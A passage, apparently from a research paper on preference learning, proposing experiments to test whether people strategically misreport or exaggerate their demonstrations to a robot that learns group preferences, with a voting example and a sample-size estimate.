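The last two claims are central to the theory, and an experiment could test them directly by paying people according to what the robot does. The payments would fix each person's utilities, so the researchers would know which arm was best for the group. The three-person vote would make a simple test. If a participant with utilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) learns that the other two have pulled arms 2 and 3, the theory predicts a false pull when the demonstration weight κ is below 1/3 and an honest one when it is above. Researchers could vary κ through the payments and see whether people switch near 1/3.

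Exaggeration over many demonstrations would be harder to detect, because honest operators also make mistakes. A comparison group could drive a robot that doesn't learn, which would give them no reason to mislead it. In the two-operator example, mild exaggeration only lowers the share of rounds in which operator 1 cleans the kitchen from 34 to 26 per cent. An experiment would need roughly 510 demonstrations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and more if participants varied a lot. The Oxford study collected 8,000 choices from its 80 participants, so an experiment of this size seems feasible.
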